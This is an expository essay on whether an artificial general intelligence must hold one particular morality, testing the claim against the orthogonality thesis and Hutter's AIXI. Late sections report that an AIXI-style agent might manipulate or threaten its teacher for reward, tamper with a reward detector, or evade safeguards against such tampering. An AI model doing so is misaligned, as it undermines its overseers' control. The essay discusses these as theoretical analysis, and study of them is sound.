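# Must an artificial general intelligence hold a particular morality? The claim tested against Hutter's AIXI

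## The claim and what it would take to refute it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a program that can do the whole range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a typical human. Such definitions don't specify the program's goals, and people disagree about whether its intelligence would determine them. Some people think that any program able to think at a human level must, by its nature, hold one particular morality. This report calls this view the necessity claim.

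Its supporters seldom set it out as a formal thesis. More often it turns up as a reassurance. Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, a paper he aimed mainly at philosophers, describes it as the instinct that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality". Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, files it with other "inevitablist" views, such as the idea that an AI with the goal of making paperclips would think the goal over, find it stupid and come round to valuing all sapient life. The main rival is the orthogonality thesis of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which is roughly that intelligence and goals can vary independently. People who side with Bostrom often point to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, which maximises a reward that comes from outside it. AIXI looks like a plain counterexample to the necessity claim. Whether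 it is one depends on what the claim means, and there are at least four versions:

- By definition: a program that lacked the morality would not count as intelligent.
- By reflection: every intelligent agent that thinks hard enough about its goals arrives at the same morality.
- By construction: every feasible way of building an AGI instils the morality, whether or not the builders intend it.
- By payoff: every AGI behaves morally because moral behaviour serves whatever else it is after.

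### Having values and having a particular morality

All four versions are stronger than the claim that an AGI has values of some sort. An agent that chooses between actions needs some way to rank their outcomes, but it can use any criterion. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain. This ranking guides the agent's planning as "better" and "worse" guide a person's, but it has no moral content.

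So an argument that intelligence requires preferences, which is easy enough to accept, establishes only this:

*For every AGI there is some ranking of outcomes that it uses.*

The necessity claim reverses the order of the quantifiers:

*There is some one morality that every AGI holds.*

The second statement does not follow from the first, just as everybody having a birthday does not imply that everybody has the same birthday.

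The morality in question also needs some content, and the variety among humans already makes that content hard to specify. Armstrong's survey of human motivation includes religious saints, serial killers, people of great empathy and the crowds who once enjoyed public executions, all of whom had human-level intelligence. A defender can answer that they share a moral core, but a core held by both the saints and the execution crowds would have to be so minimal that we could predict very little from it about how a machine would behave. The defender can also answer that the killers never reflected properly, which may be true, but this answer falls back on the reflection version of the claim.

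### Two senses of intelligence

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Shane Legg and Hutter define it similarly, as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Müller and Cannon's *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) contrasts this definition with a broader sense of the word that includes the ability to examine and revise one's goals.

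Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how the two senses can differ. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He will accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, because the man could still be superb at working out how to get what he wants, which would make him highly intelligent in the narrower sense.

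If "intelligence" means only being good at achieving goals, one coherent description of an agent that is intelligent but lacks the morality is enough to refute the definitional version of the necessity claim, whether or not anybody could build the agent. A broader sense that includes the ability to judge goals helps the defender less than it seems to. Being able to judge goals does not guarantee a particular verdict on them, so the defender has to write the verdict into the definition as well. The defender is free to do this, but Yudkowsky objects that such "thick" definitions change nothing about the machine. If an agent can enclose a star in solar collectors, refusing to call it "intelligent" does not reduce its power. The necessity claim would then be true by definition, but it would not establish anything about programs that can do everything a human can do.

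*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) makes the distinction in terms of intelligence, which means optimising for a given goal, and wisdom, which means asking whether the goal merits pursuit. Most working definitions of AGI describe capability and leave goals open, which seems right. But moral competence, in the sense of giving good answers to moral questions, plausibly does come with general intelligence. Armstrong's test for human-level AI includes debating the proper role of religion in politics at least as well as an average person, and a program that can do the whole range of human intellectual tasks can presumably also write a decent critique of its own goal when asked. Whether it would act on its answers remains open.

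### Bostrom's thesis and its exceptions

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom's thesis concerns only final goals. He holds that an agent could in principle have "more or less any final goal" however intelligent it is, including odd ones such as counting the grains of sand on a particular island or calculating digits of pi forever.

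The "more or less" is there for a reason. Armstrong grants that the thesis is false if one takes it literally, and he lists the exceptions:

- Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be an idiot will not stay clever for long, and it is hard to see how it became clever in the first place. The same goes for an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be an idiot.
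- Some goals recede as the agent improves. A Gödel statement for a reasoning system is a sentence that the system cannot prove so long as it is consistent. An agent might want to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become, and becoming that being would put the proof out of reach.
- Some goals are too complicated to use. If it takes five planets' worth of material to write the goal down, or five years to check it each time, the agent cannot function.

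Bostrom adds that a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complex goal. Yudkowsky excludes goals that contradict themselves, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. After listing exceptions, Armstrong restricts his thesis to the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's intelligence.

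None of these exceptions concerns ethics. They rule out the goal of being stupid, but not the goals of being cruel or making paperclips. To support the necessity claim with these exceptions, a defender would have to show that every goal except the moral one undermines itself in a comparable way.

Even refuting the orthogonality thesis would not be enough to establish the necessity claim. Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for the superintelligent machines that humans might design. Under incompleteness, there are some goals that no such machine could have. Under convergence, all such machines end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness would refute the thesis, but the necessity claim requires convergence on a single goal. If somebody proved that no intelligent agent can have computing digits of pi as its final goal, Bostrom's thesis would need another exception,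 but the proof would not support the necessity claim.

### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

The reflection version is harder to refute, because its defenders can admit that an intelligent agent might start with any goal. Their claim is about the goals it ends up with. David Hume gives the classic reason for doubt in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, where he argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reasoning discovers what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market, and if he wanted nothing, he would not care about the total. On this view, a desire is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or the person chooses means that will not work. Someone who wants a fruit because they think it tastes good stops wanting it on learning that it tastes bad. Where there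 is no such mistake, reason has nothing to correct, so Hume finds nothing contrary to reason in someone who would "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

If Hume is right, reflection can correct an AGI's beliefs and plans without changing its final goal. He also explained why reflection seems to do more in people. Benevolence and kindness to children are what he calls calm desires, which move us without much feeling, so we mistake them for reason. A person who becomes kinder through reflection may already have had the desire to be kind. If so, her case is poor evidence that reflection would make a program kind when it started without that desire.

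Many philosophers reject Hume's account, but Bostrom does not rely on it alone. He argues that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent and never acquire those beliefs.

How far reflection could take an agent depends on two further views. Moral realism, in its basic form, is the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) gives the example of Nigel, who has made a promise. For a realist, "Nigel has an obligation to keep his promise" reports a fact, much as "Nyx is a black cat" does. Some accounts add that the facts are independent of human thought and practice, so the true claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. An argument that every possible intelligence must recognise these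 facts presumably needs that addition, so "realism" has the stronger sense from here on. Realism is not itself a morality, since realists disagree about which moral claims are true.

Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily gives some motive to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes an unrepentant criminal who, hoping for a lighter sentence, tells the judge in a remorseful tone that what he did was wrong. According to the internalist, he has not made the moral judgement and is only using the word "wrong". An externalist, who denies the necessary link, can allow that he believes what he says and does not care. Most internalists today accept that the motive can be weak, that other desires can outweigh it, and that depression can remove it altogether.

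Together, the two views give the agent in the reflection version a single answer to discover and some motive to follow it. They don't ensure that this motive is stronger than the agent's existing goal, or that the agent starts reflecting at all. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, accepts that a superintelligence would probably be able to reconsider its goals, but points out that one whose only final goal is paperclips would normally have no motive to change it, since the change would mean fewer paperclips. Another argument, which goes back to Kant, relies on neither view and tries to derive morality from what it is to act for reasons at all.

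A counterexample to the reflection version must be an agent that can reflect. Müller and Cannon note that AIXI cannot revise its reward function, so a defender can dismiss it as an agent that never considered the question. What Yudkowsky calls the strong form of orthogonality is more relevant. If aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip, we would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many. According to the strong form, an agent that simply wants paperclips can be at least as good at making them as we would be under that offer, without a blind spot that hides from it how pointless paperclips are. If such an agent did need a blind spot, and the blind spot made it less capable, the strong form would be false and the reflection version would have real support.

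### What engineers can build

Arguments about possible minds are much weaker against the construction version. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build it, and it therefore can't be a counterexample to a claim about agents that people can build. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. The relevant evidence concerns training methods, evolution, and which abilities a system can learn without also acquiring particular motives. As Dung points out, anyone who wants to undermine the orthogonality thesis has to show that having certain final goals is a precondition for having or learning certain problem-solving abilities.

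Some writers argue in this direction. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the complete separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be true of organisms, but by itself it supports only the weaker of the two statements about rankings, that every evolved intelligence has some values. The values that evolution most obviously supplies concern the organism's own survival. The philosopher Peter Railton comes closer to supporting the claim. In Dung's account, he suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation may depend on each other, so that removing the moral part would damage the rest.

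Railton does not claim that this is the only way to build a superintelligence. His conclusion is about what happens by default and, as Dung says, is compatible with the letter of the orthogonality thesis. If true, it would still be important, because it would make amoral machines unlikely. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes orthogonality to mean that high capability "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goals, such as human welfare or the moral good. Orthogonality in this sense is enough to refute a claim of necessity, but it leaves almost entirely open how likely such goals are.

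The construction version is still hard to defend because of the word "every". Its defender has to cover the methods that careful developers would choose and also those of people who work hard to build a program without scruples. Armstrong stresses that designers with immoral goals who suspected that their machines would drift towards morality would use every trick they had to prevent it.

### Good conduct without good goals

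Unlike the others, the payoff version does not require the program to have a moral motive. People act rightly for many reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the desire to be well regarded by one's neighbours as one. An AGI whose goal is to make paperclips might keep its contracts because suppliers stop dealing with cheats. It would then act rightly only as far as its circumstances made doing so serve its goal. The relevant evidence is therefore whether others can detect a breach, whether they can punish it, and how much the program still needs them. A single realistic situation in which an AGI gains by acting wrongly, and can work that out, is enough to refute this version as a universal claim.

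Payoff could change an agent's goals as well as its conduct. Bostrom observes that an agent may miss out on good deals if potential partners cannot trust it to fulfil its side. If they can inspect its goals, the agent has an instrumental reason to adopt keeping its commitments as a new final goal, something it values for its own sake, and to let them verify the change. Self-interest could therefore lead to something resembling a moral goal, but only if partners can inspect the agent's goals and the deals are worth the change. Even then, the new goal would cover only promise-keeping, which two agents could share while agreeing on nothing else, including whether anyone outside the deal matters.

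## How AIXI works and where its goal comes from

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He wanted to state precisely the problem that AI research was trying to solve, and he began by assuming unlimited computing power. That assumption makes chess trivial, because a program can search every line of play, but it doesn't make driving a car trivial, because nobody has stated exactly what the problem is. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter suggests AIXI as the missing definition, and researchers still use it that way. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls it a useful theoretical model of powerful goal-driven AIs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, puts "Universal AI" at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence, beyond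 human-level AGI and superintelligence.

### Actions, observations and rewards

At each step, an agent outputs an action and its environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the list of actions and percepts so far, and the agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from any history. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain. Its observations come from a camera and a microphone, and its actions drive a loudspeaker and the motors in its limbs. Its reward combines a measure of its own condition, such as the battery level, with rewards and punishments from a teacher.

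"Environment" therefore covers everything except the mechanism that chooses the actions. It includes the robot's battery gauge, even though the gauge sits inside the robot, and any circuit that turns the gauge reading and the teacher's button presses into one number. In Hutter's formal version, the agent and the environment are two computers that pass symbols back and forth, each with a working memory that the other cannot read. The agent receives the rewards but has to infer the rule behind them.

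The agent and the environment each receive symbols and send symbols back, so without the reward the set-up would be symmetrical. Hutter deliberately breaks the symmetry because he expects that humans will eventually be the agent's environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Where the only possible rewards are 1 and 0, he calls 1 "good" or "correct" and 0 "bad" or "error". These labels for two numbers are about as close as the formalism comes to moral vocabulary.

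The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over its whole life, rather than the largest reward at the next step. This requires planning. For example, a chess program that is rewarded only for winning a game, and that looks only one move ahead, has no reason to prefer one opening move to another. With unlimited computing power, planning is straightforward if the agent knows how the environment responds to each action. AIXI is Hutter's proposal for an agent that starts without this knowledge.

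### Weighing every program

For the agent's starting beliefs, Hutter adapted a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, now known as Solomonoff induction. Take a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it coin flips in place of a program. Solomonoff's universal prior gives a string of symbols the probability that the machine's output starts with that string. Any particular program of 10 bits has a chance of 1 in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024, of coming up. In general a program of $\ell$ bits gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. (The programming language has to be one in which no complete program is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.)

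The prior gives every program some starting weight, following Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence. It gives shorter programs more weight, following Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses.

The predictor then learns by discarding programs that contradict the data. If the data are the binary digits of pi, each new digit eliminates all the programs that would have printed the other one, and a short program that computes pi soon holds most of the remaining weight. Solomonoff proved that this works for any source of data whose probabilities a program can compute. If the shortest such program has $K$ bits, the expected sum of the squared errors in the predicted probabilities of the next bit, over an infinite sequence, is at most about $0.35K$ plus a constant. Because this sum is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero. Leike and Hutter (2015),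 in *On the Computability of AIXI*, give the result in terms of wrong guesses. If a predictor that knew the true source would make $E$ errors, Solomonoff's would make at most $E$ plus a term that grows like the square root of $E$.

In AIXI, a hypothesis is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. Random environments need no separate treatment because they amount to mixtures of deterministic ones. Since every percept includes a reward, each hypothesis describes both the world and the rule for giving rewards. AIXI learns what earns reward the same way it learns what it will observe next, by discarding programs whose predictions were wrong.

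### The equation

The third ingredient is the choice of action. Hutter writes the simplest version of the whole agent in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a_k$, $o_k$ and $r_k$ are the action, the observation and the reward at the current step $k$, and $m$ is the last step of the agent's life. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

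- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight of a program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long.
- The condition under the last sum picks out the programs that, when the universal machine $U$ runs them on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, output exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. The percepts before step $k$ are the ones the agent really received, so any program that contradicts the history drops out. The percepts from step $k$ onwards are one possible future, and the sum is the combined weight of the surviving programs that predict it.
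- $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ is the total reward the agent would collect in that future.
- Each remaining $\sum$ averages over the percepts that might come back after an action, and each $\max$ picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent sees the result of one action before it chooses the next. A chess program searches in much the same way, except that it expects an opponent's best reply where AIXI takes an average.
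- $\arg\max$ returns the action at the start of the best plan. AIXI performs it, receives a percept and does the whole calculation again.

The weights of the surviving programs don't add up to 1, but dividing them all by the same number would not change which action ranks highest, so Hutter leaves the division out.

Nearly everything in the formula concerns what will happen and how to search through the possibilities. Only the sum $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ expresses the agent's goal, and the numbers in it come from outside the agent. Hutter writes in his introduction that the goal of AI systems should be to be useful to humans, but no term in the equation represents that goal. If AIXI turned out to be useful, it would be because someone had arranged for useful actions to bring reward.

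### One agent, two reward-givers

In a toy case, the agent can help or harm somebody at each step, and it observes only its reward. Its only hypotheses are a 10-bit program that gives a reward of 1 for helping and 0 for harming, and an 11-bit program that does the reverse. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/2,048, which become 2/3 and 1/3 when scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the agent lives for 100 steps. At the first step, helping has an expected reward of 2/3 and harming has an expected reward of 1/3. The reward will reveal which program is right whichever action the agent takes, so it can count on full reward for the other 99 steps. It therefore helps. If the reward is 1, the 11-bit program's prediction was false, so that program is ruled out and the agent keeps helping for the rest of its life. If the reward is 0, the 10-bit program is ruled out instead. The 11-bit program then has all the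 weight, and the agent harms at every later step.

So two identical copies of the agent behave in opposite ways from the second step onwards because different people reward them. The table gives the total reward over 100 steps, with two inflexible agents for comparison.

| Agent | If the giver rewards helping | If the giver rewards harming | Expected total at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
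| AIXI with two programs | 100 | 99 | 99.7 |
| Always helps | 100 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Always harms | 0 | 100 | 33.3 |

The agent's first action is helpful because the program that rewards helping is one bit shorter than the one that rewards harming, not because the agent has good will. If the program that rewards harming were shorter, the agent would start by harming. "Help" and "harm" are also our labels for the agent's two output symbols, and swapping the labels would not change its calculation.

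The full AIXI would take longer to learn which behavior is rewarded, because it starts with infinitely many programs and infinitely many of them are still consistent with a single reward of 0. One of these gives no reward at the first step and rewards helping at every step after that. It is probably longer than the program that simply rewards harming, so it has less weight, and a few more rewards would settle whether helping or harming is rewarded. In principle, AIXI could also learn a stranger rule, such as rewarding help on weekdays and harm on Sundays, because that rule is computable too.

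AIXI can know about morality and still act only to maximize expected reward. If a human teacher rewards it for kindness, the programs that survive will be those that accurately predict what the teacher finds kind. AIXI might even become better than the teacher at predicting the teacher's moral verdicts. But these predictions affect its actions only through the rewards they lead it to expect. Children who learn to share because their parents praise them often keep sharing after the praise stops, whereas AIXI would stop once its surviving programs predicted that sharing would no longer bring reward, now or later. This resembles Hume's view that reason works out causes in the service of a desire it did not supply.

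AIXI keeps a perfect record of its history and otherwise starts with only general machinery: a universal machine, a lifetime, and the sets of possible actions and percepts. None of these contains a moral principle or the teacher's principle. If the teacher rewards AIXI for a tidy room, AIXI pursues the reward, not the tidiness. Hutter says a robot with an AIXI brain might manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward. He leaves open whether pure reward maximisers would be friendly or would be egoists, psychopaths or killers, adding that many such answers probably depend on the agent's upbringing. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, treat the dependence on reward as a restriction. Standard AIXI covers only agents "that maximize an external reward signal", and they extend it to other utility functions.

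When a decent person gives the reward, the morality seems to have moved from the agent to that person, as a defender of the necessity claim could object. This doesn't support the claim, because the agent works equally well when the reward comes from a cruel person or a thermostat.

A better objection is that the example is circular because it stipulates that the agent is amoral. It does stipulate this, but a counterexample to the definitional version of the claim only needs to be a coherent description, and the equation is one. The remaining question is whether the agent it describes is intelligent.

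### In what sense AIXI is the most intelligent agent

In the abstract of his original paper, Hutter says he gives "strong arguments" that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He proved less than this in the paper, and one part of his result is true by construction. He ranks one policy as at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward, calculated using the universal prior, is at least as high after every possible history. AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises this expected reward, so it ranks highest.

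Hutter also proves theorems about AIXI's beliefs. He shows that the universal prior, in the version that responds to actions, gives every computable environment a weight that depends only on the length of its shortest description. From this he derives that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in any computable environment. His stated main claim is that AIXI is universally optimal, meaning that no other program solves problems or learns significantly faster, counted in steps. He does not prove this, writing only that "we expect" it.

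Two of his examples show why a proof is hard to get. In the first, an agent's opening move sends it to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. There are two versions of this world, and the move that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other. An agent that doesn't know which version it is in can lose all later reward on its first move, however clever it is, so no agent can do well in both. With the two reward-givers above, a wrong first guess loses only one unit of reward. In the second example, only one of a great many actions earns any reward. The agent has no clue which one it is, so it can only try them one by one, and with a million actions it may fail 999,999 times.

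AIXI also faces a difficulty that does not arise in pure prediction. The convergence theorem covers only the consequences of actions AIXI takes, so it guarantees nothing about the actions AIXI never tries, which may be better.

Hutter's later results use weaker standards that an agent can actually meet. He proved the main ones in 2002, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, and they became part of the theory that he set out at length in his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*:

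- AIXI is Pareto optimal. No other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one.
- It is also balanced Pareto optimal, which roughly rules out a rival that gains a lot in many environments in exchange for small losses in a few.
- A variant of AIXI is self-optimising. A policy has this property if its average reward per step approaches the best possible average as its life gets longer. The heaven-and-hell example shows that no policy can have it across all environments. Hutter proved that if any policy has it for some restricted class of environments, then the AIXI-style agent for that class has it too. Such classes include repeated games, prediction problems and slot machines with unknown odds.

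Hutter describes Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, which is a modest claim. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers had hoped for a stronger result, that AIXI would almost surely come to act optimally in any computable environment, but that it does not when its universal prior is badly chosen. Adding deliberate exploration to the agent can fix this.

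AIXI is therefore "most intelligent" in a definite but limited sense. It has the highest expected reward of any policy when the universal prior supplies the probabilities, but a policy designed for a particular environment will often beat it there. This is probably enough to test the definitional version of the claim. An agent that can learn to predict any computable world, and that plans as well as its predictions allow, is intelligent in the sense of being good at achieving goals, if anything is.

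A defender of the claim could object to how this ordering ranks the agents in the toy case. The agent that always helps has an expected total reward of 66.7 and AIXI has 99.7, so the ordering ranks the helpful agent as less intelligent and counts its refusal to harm purely as a failure to adapt. Someone who thinks the refusal shows a better grasp of the situation has to reject the ordering and use "intelligence" in the broader sense that includes judging goals.

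### Why nobody can compute it

To apply the equation, AIXI has to identify which programs agree with its history. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, others loop forever without printing, and no general procedure can distinguish the two. A computer can run more programs for longer and add the weight of each one that produces the right output. The total approaches the true value from below, but the computer can never calculate how large the remaining gap is.

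A quantity of this sort may still be limit computable, which means that some program produces a stream of provisional answers that eventually come as close to the right one as you like, although there is no way to tell when they have. Leike and Hutter regard this as the minimum for an ideal that is to guide practical research. Hutter had described AIXI as limit computable in 2012, but the 2015 paper shows that by default it isn't, for two reasons. First, two actions may have exactly the same expected reward, and although either would then do, it is hard to find out that they are tied. Second, for an agent with an unlimited lifetime, Hutter's original formula takes into account only futures in which the percepts never stop coming, which is even harder to check. Leike and Hutter solve the first problem by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best, and the second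 by defining the value of a policy step by step. The resulting agent is limit computable and very nearly as good as the ideal, but nobody could run it to completion.

All of this trouble comes from the range of hypotheses. Hutter notes that when the environment is known and computable, and the lifetime and the sets of actions and percepts are finite, the best policy is computable. The agent with two programs would run on any laptop. It is far from generally intelligent, but its goal has the same form as AIXI's, a sum of rewards from outside. After a single reward of 0, it would switch from helping to harming.

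## AIXI with other goals: the argument that any goal will do

The two copies of AIXI that ended up helping and harming both had reward as their final goal. Their example therefore leaves open the view that an ideally intelligent agent can have only reward as its final goal. Stuart Armstrong argues instead that such an agent could have more or less any final goal.

### Armstrong's argument

The simplest version is in an early draft of *General purpose intelligence*. Applied to the necessity claim, it runs:

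1. Pursuing any goal is equivalent to maximising some utility function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome.
2. AIXI is the best possible maximiser of utility functions, give or take a fixed constant.
3. AIXI works for whatever utility function somebody plugs into it.
4. So for any goal there could be an ideally intelligent agent that pursues it.
5. Many of these goals have nothing to do with morality, so an ideally intelligent agent need not hold any particular morality.

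The argument applies equally to moral agents, even those that follow deontological ethics, which judges acts by whether they conform to duties rather than by their results. Armstrong points out that many deontological systems are equivalent to a utility function that gives 1 if the agent always makes the correct decision and 0 otherwise. An AIXI with this function would choose whatever gave it the best chance of always deciding correctly. Somebody could equally write a function that gives 1 if the agent always makes the wrong decision, and an AIXI with that function would plan just as well.

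If the function counted correct decisions, the agent would break one promise today to keep two tomorrow, the sort of trade that deontologists usually forbid. Armstrong's all-or-nothing function never allows this. But once the agent has made a decision that it knows was wrong, every possible future scores 0, so it has no reason to prefer one to another. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, also holds that utility functions can express rules, and adds that they can settle what to do when rules conflict. He notes that the preferences must be complete, so that the agent can compare any two outcomes, and transitive, so that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C. A morality on which some goods are incomparable does not meet the completeness condition.

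Armstrong also supports his first premise by saying that any agent that makes a finite number of decisions can be seen as maximising some utility function. This is true, but it proves less than he needs. For any agent, one can write a function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, so even a stone lying still maximises such a function. The published version of *General purpose intelligence* distinguishes descriptive utility functions, which summarise preferences the agent already has, from prescriptive ones, which the designers put in the program and the agent consults. Designers can replace a utility function while leaving the planning unchanged only if the function is prescriptive.

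The premise that AIXI is the best maximiser is less well supported than Armstrong suggests. Hutter's results are more limited, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) weakened them further by showing that every policy is Pareto optimal. But the argument needs only an agent that is highly intelligent whichever goal it has, not the best possible one. AIXI's shortcomings help the necessity claim only if they don't affect agents with moral goals.

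The remaining premise is that AIXI works with any utility function. Standard AIXI uses a sum of rewards instead, so Armstrong rewrote the argument to fit in the published paper. He says there that any *measurable* goal can be paired with a reward signal, which the agent gets for bringing about the states of the world that the goal calls for. In a footnote, he mentions that measuring a goal raises "subtle issues" but sets them aside. He also became more cautious about the result, changing his description of the orthogonality thesis for ideal agents from "seems trivially true" in the draft to "seems true" in the published paper.

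The version with rewards resembles the reward hypothesis in reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Some theorems establish when a sum of rewards can represent an agent's preferences, but as Wyeth and Hutter note, they typically assume that the agent's current situation contains everything relevant to what happens next, an assumption AIXI does not make.

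### Why AIXI cannot simply want diamonds

Yudkowsky accepts the orthogonality thesis but doubts that AIXI demonstrates it, because of the issues in Armstrong's footnote. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, he says that AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limits on running time and program length, can only care about "direct functions of its sensory data", such as a reward signal, and that it would not be easy to make it care about creating huge diamonds. The full AIXI's goals are restricted in the same way.

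AIXI's equation adds up numbers read from AIXI's percepts. A designer could replace the reward with another such number, such as the number of blue pixels in the camera image, without changing the rest of the equation. But the number of diamonds in the world is not part of any percept. The designer could connect a diamond detector to the reward channel, as Armstrong's paper suggests, but AIXI would then pursue a high reading, just as it pursued the teacher's reward and not the tidy room. Tampering with the detector would produce one as effectively as making diamonds. For this reason, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* holds that AIXI "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks".

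In a sense AIXI knows about diamonds, since it learns to predict everything it sees. But its knowledge consists of a huge collection of programs whose only common feature is that they take in actions and output percepts. The calculations in between can take any form. One program might track atoms, another might calculate quantum fields, and a third might use a compressed scheme in which no variable corresponds to an object. AIXI never has to work out which parts of these calculations represent diamonds, because it uses only the percepts at the end. A designer who wants an agent that minimises suffering faces the same problem, because the programs share no list of the world's contents in which to look up suffering.

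*Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) makes a similar complaint, that AIXI's model of the environment has no states to which anyone could attach values. Later work, including *Embedded Agency*, treats this as a general problem for AI design. Diamonds are the standard test case because they are easy to define without settling any ethical questions. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms that are covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. Yet *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes specifying an agent that would make as much diamond as possible as a difficult open problem, even given vast computing power.

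Restricting an agent's hypotheses can make its goal easier to specify, but it can also exclude the true hypothesis. *Ontology identification* describes an agent like AIXI that considers only worlds made of atoms, as physicists around 1900 understood them. Every hypothesis contains atoms with positions and bonds, so a designer can easily write a function that counts diamonds. But our universe is nuclear and quantum-mechanical, so all of the agent's hypotheses are false. The agent would have to use whichever one best fitted its percepts, and the "carbon atoms" in that hypothesis might not match the carbon in the world. If the designer allows every hypothesis instead, the agent might find the true one, but the designer has no fixed terms in which to define the goal.

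People face a mild version of this when science changes. Someone who wanted a warm house still wanted one after learning that heat is the movement of molecules. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) is about how a machine could do the same. If its utility depends on temperature, and it discovers that temperature depends on the movement of atoms, it can redefine its goal in terms of atoms. But if it then moves to a quantum theory in which atoms aren't fundamental or even clearly defined, it may be unable to redefine the goal again. AIXI avoids such crises because its goal is defined in terms of percepts, and its set of possible percepts never changes, however much its physics does. But this also means that its goal can only be about percepts.

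This damages Armstrong's third premise, but it gives little support to the necessity claim. If AIXI can only care about its percepts, it can't have moral concern for other people, just as it can't care about diamonds. If all ideal agents were like this, none could have a moral final goal, which would be worse for the claim than orthogonality is. Yudkowsky doesn't think his example counts against orthogonality, because the thesis requires only that each goal have at least one possible agent that pursues it, and other designs may succeed where AIXI fails.

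Besides AIXI, Armstrong imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that understands the laws of physics, calculates the future and advises an obedient agent inside. This adviser already describes the world in terms of physics, which AIXI does not, so its designer could define diamonds in those terms. It is less impressive than AIXI because somebody has to tell it the physics. But it suggests that the obstacle comes from combining a fixed goal with total ignorance of what the world is made of, rather than from high intelligence itself.

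### Replacing the reward

Several researchers have tried to give an AIXI-like agent a goal other than reward. The smallest change is to define utility over the agent's whole history, including its actions, so that nobody has to send it a reward. Daniel Dewey proposed an agent of this type in 2011 and called it an observation-utility maximiser. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that a reward-maximising agent will look for ways around any safeguard that stops it from tampering with the reward, while an observation-utility maximiser has less to gain from tampering. It judges a plan to tamper with its measuring instruments by applying its current utility function to the predicted history, rather than by how high the reading would be afterwards. That history includes the tampering, so it gets a low score if the function gives no credit for fake readings.

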